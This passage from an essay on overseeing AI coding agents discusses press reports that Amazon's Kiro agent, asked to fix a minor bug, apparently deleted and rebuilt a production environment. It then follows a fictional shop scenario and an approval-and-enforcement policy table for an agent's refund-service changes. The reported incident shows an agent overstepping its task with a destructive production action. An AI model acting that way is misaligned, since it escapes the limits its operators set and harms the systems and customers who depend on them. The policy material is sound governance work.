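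Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

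Amazon sells Kiro and has a reason to protect its reputation, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. But both accounts describe a role with more power over a live system than it should have had. The missing or unenforced rule was that a second person must approve a production change. Amazon's word "misconfigured" suggests that the intended limits existed but the system didn't apply them.

A rule about scope may also have been missing. According to @IT, the engineer was using Kiro to fix a minor bug. If so, rebuilding the whole environment went far beyond the task, and a rule should have required the agent to stop. Kiro's default prompt evidently didn't prevent the action. If the newspaper's account is right, someone had either changed that setting or approved the deletion, but the public statements don't show which.

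The Stack notes that when Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, it didn't specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Two of NIST's optional controls, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, fit this case well. One requires two people to authorise a change to selected components. The other limits privileges in production and requires the organisation to review them at set intervals, which could reveal an overly powerful role before anyone uses it.

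### Friday evening at the shop

The head of payments has asked for changes to the refund fix because nobody had tested orders paid partly with a gift card. At ten past six on Friday, after the head of payments has left for the weekend, the agent submits a new commit that handles these orders. The refunds are correct, but a 500-item order takes 260 milliseconds in every timing run, which is over the 200-millisecond limit.

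The engineer who started the agent would like a waiver, since hardly anyone orders 500 items. She could call it an emergency and phone the deputy, so she works out what waiting would cost. The new rule would have changed 6,200 of last month's refunds by at most a cent each, or at most $62 for the month, about $2 a day. Keeping the old service until Monday afternoon will cost the shop about $6. This isn't an emergency, so she leaves the request in the queue, and the gate keeps the change out of use.

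The agent keeps working on its branch and finds that the code looks up the gift card's balance once for every item instead of once per order. It fixes this, and the slowest run now takes 150 milliseconds. Because the fix is a new commit, every check runs again, and finance repeats its tax comparison on Monday morning. The head of payments reads the summary that afternoon and accepts the remaining risk, and the new refund rule goes live without a waiver.

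The shop's complete policy for the refund service is:

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Intended outcome | Customers who pay in dollars and return an order in parts get back exactly what they paid |
| Acceptance criteria | For orders first returned after the release: $3.34, $3.33 and $3.33 for the three mugs; every refund within a cent of the item's share, with an exact total; under 200 milliseconds for 500 items |
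| Must not change | Last quarter's tax figures and refunds already paid |
| Stop and ask | The agent stops before editing code that another program uses |
| New criteria | Only the head of payments approves a new version, and every check then runs again |
| Required evidence | Hidden tests, 100,000 random orders, 20 timing runs, a comparison with last month's refunds and finance's tax comparison, all for the exact commit |
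| Accepting authority | The head of payments, for up to 18 decisions a week |
| Deputy | The payments operations manager |
| Cannot accept | Any agent, and the engineer who started the agent |
| Meaning of approval | The approver has read the summary, including what nobody tested, and accepts the remaining risk for the shop |
| Refusal | Stops the release unless the chief executive accepts the change in writing |
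| Reserved decisions | What customers get back, releasing changes to refund amounts, past refund records, tax calculations, customer data, new kinds of refund email, and loosening any control |
| Preauthorised limit | Faster queries that leave every refund the same: at most 100 lines in five files, four changes a day and 20 a week |
| Audits of that limit | The first 120 changes, then one in four at random |
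| No reply | The change stays out of use, and the request moves to another person or closes |
| Failed criterion | Repair the code, revise the criterion or seek a waiver within two working days |
| Missing or contradictory evidence | The owner of the check explains it within three working days |
| Outgrown scope | The agent stops, and the head of payments splits or redefines the task within one working day |
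| Absence | The request passes to the deputy after four working hours |
| Waiver | One requirement, one change, a reason, compensating measures and an expiry date; the head of engineering approves it, jointly with the head of payments if it affects refunds |
| Emergency | Pause or restore first; the person on call may accept a repair on fewer checks, with a full review within two working days |
| Count of exceptions | Three emergencies in a quarter, or a second waiver of the same requirement, trigger a review of the rule |
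| Enforcement | Agents can't approve, merge outside the limit, or edit the criteria, hidden tests or protection settings |
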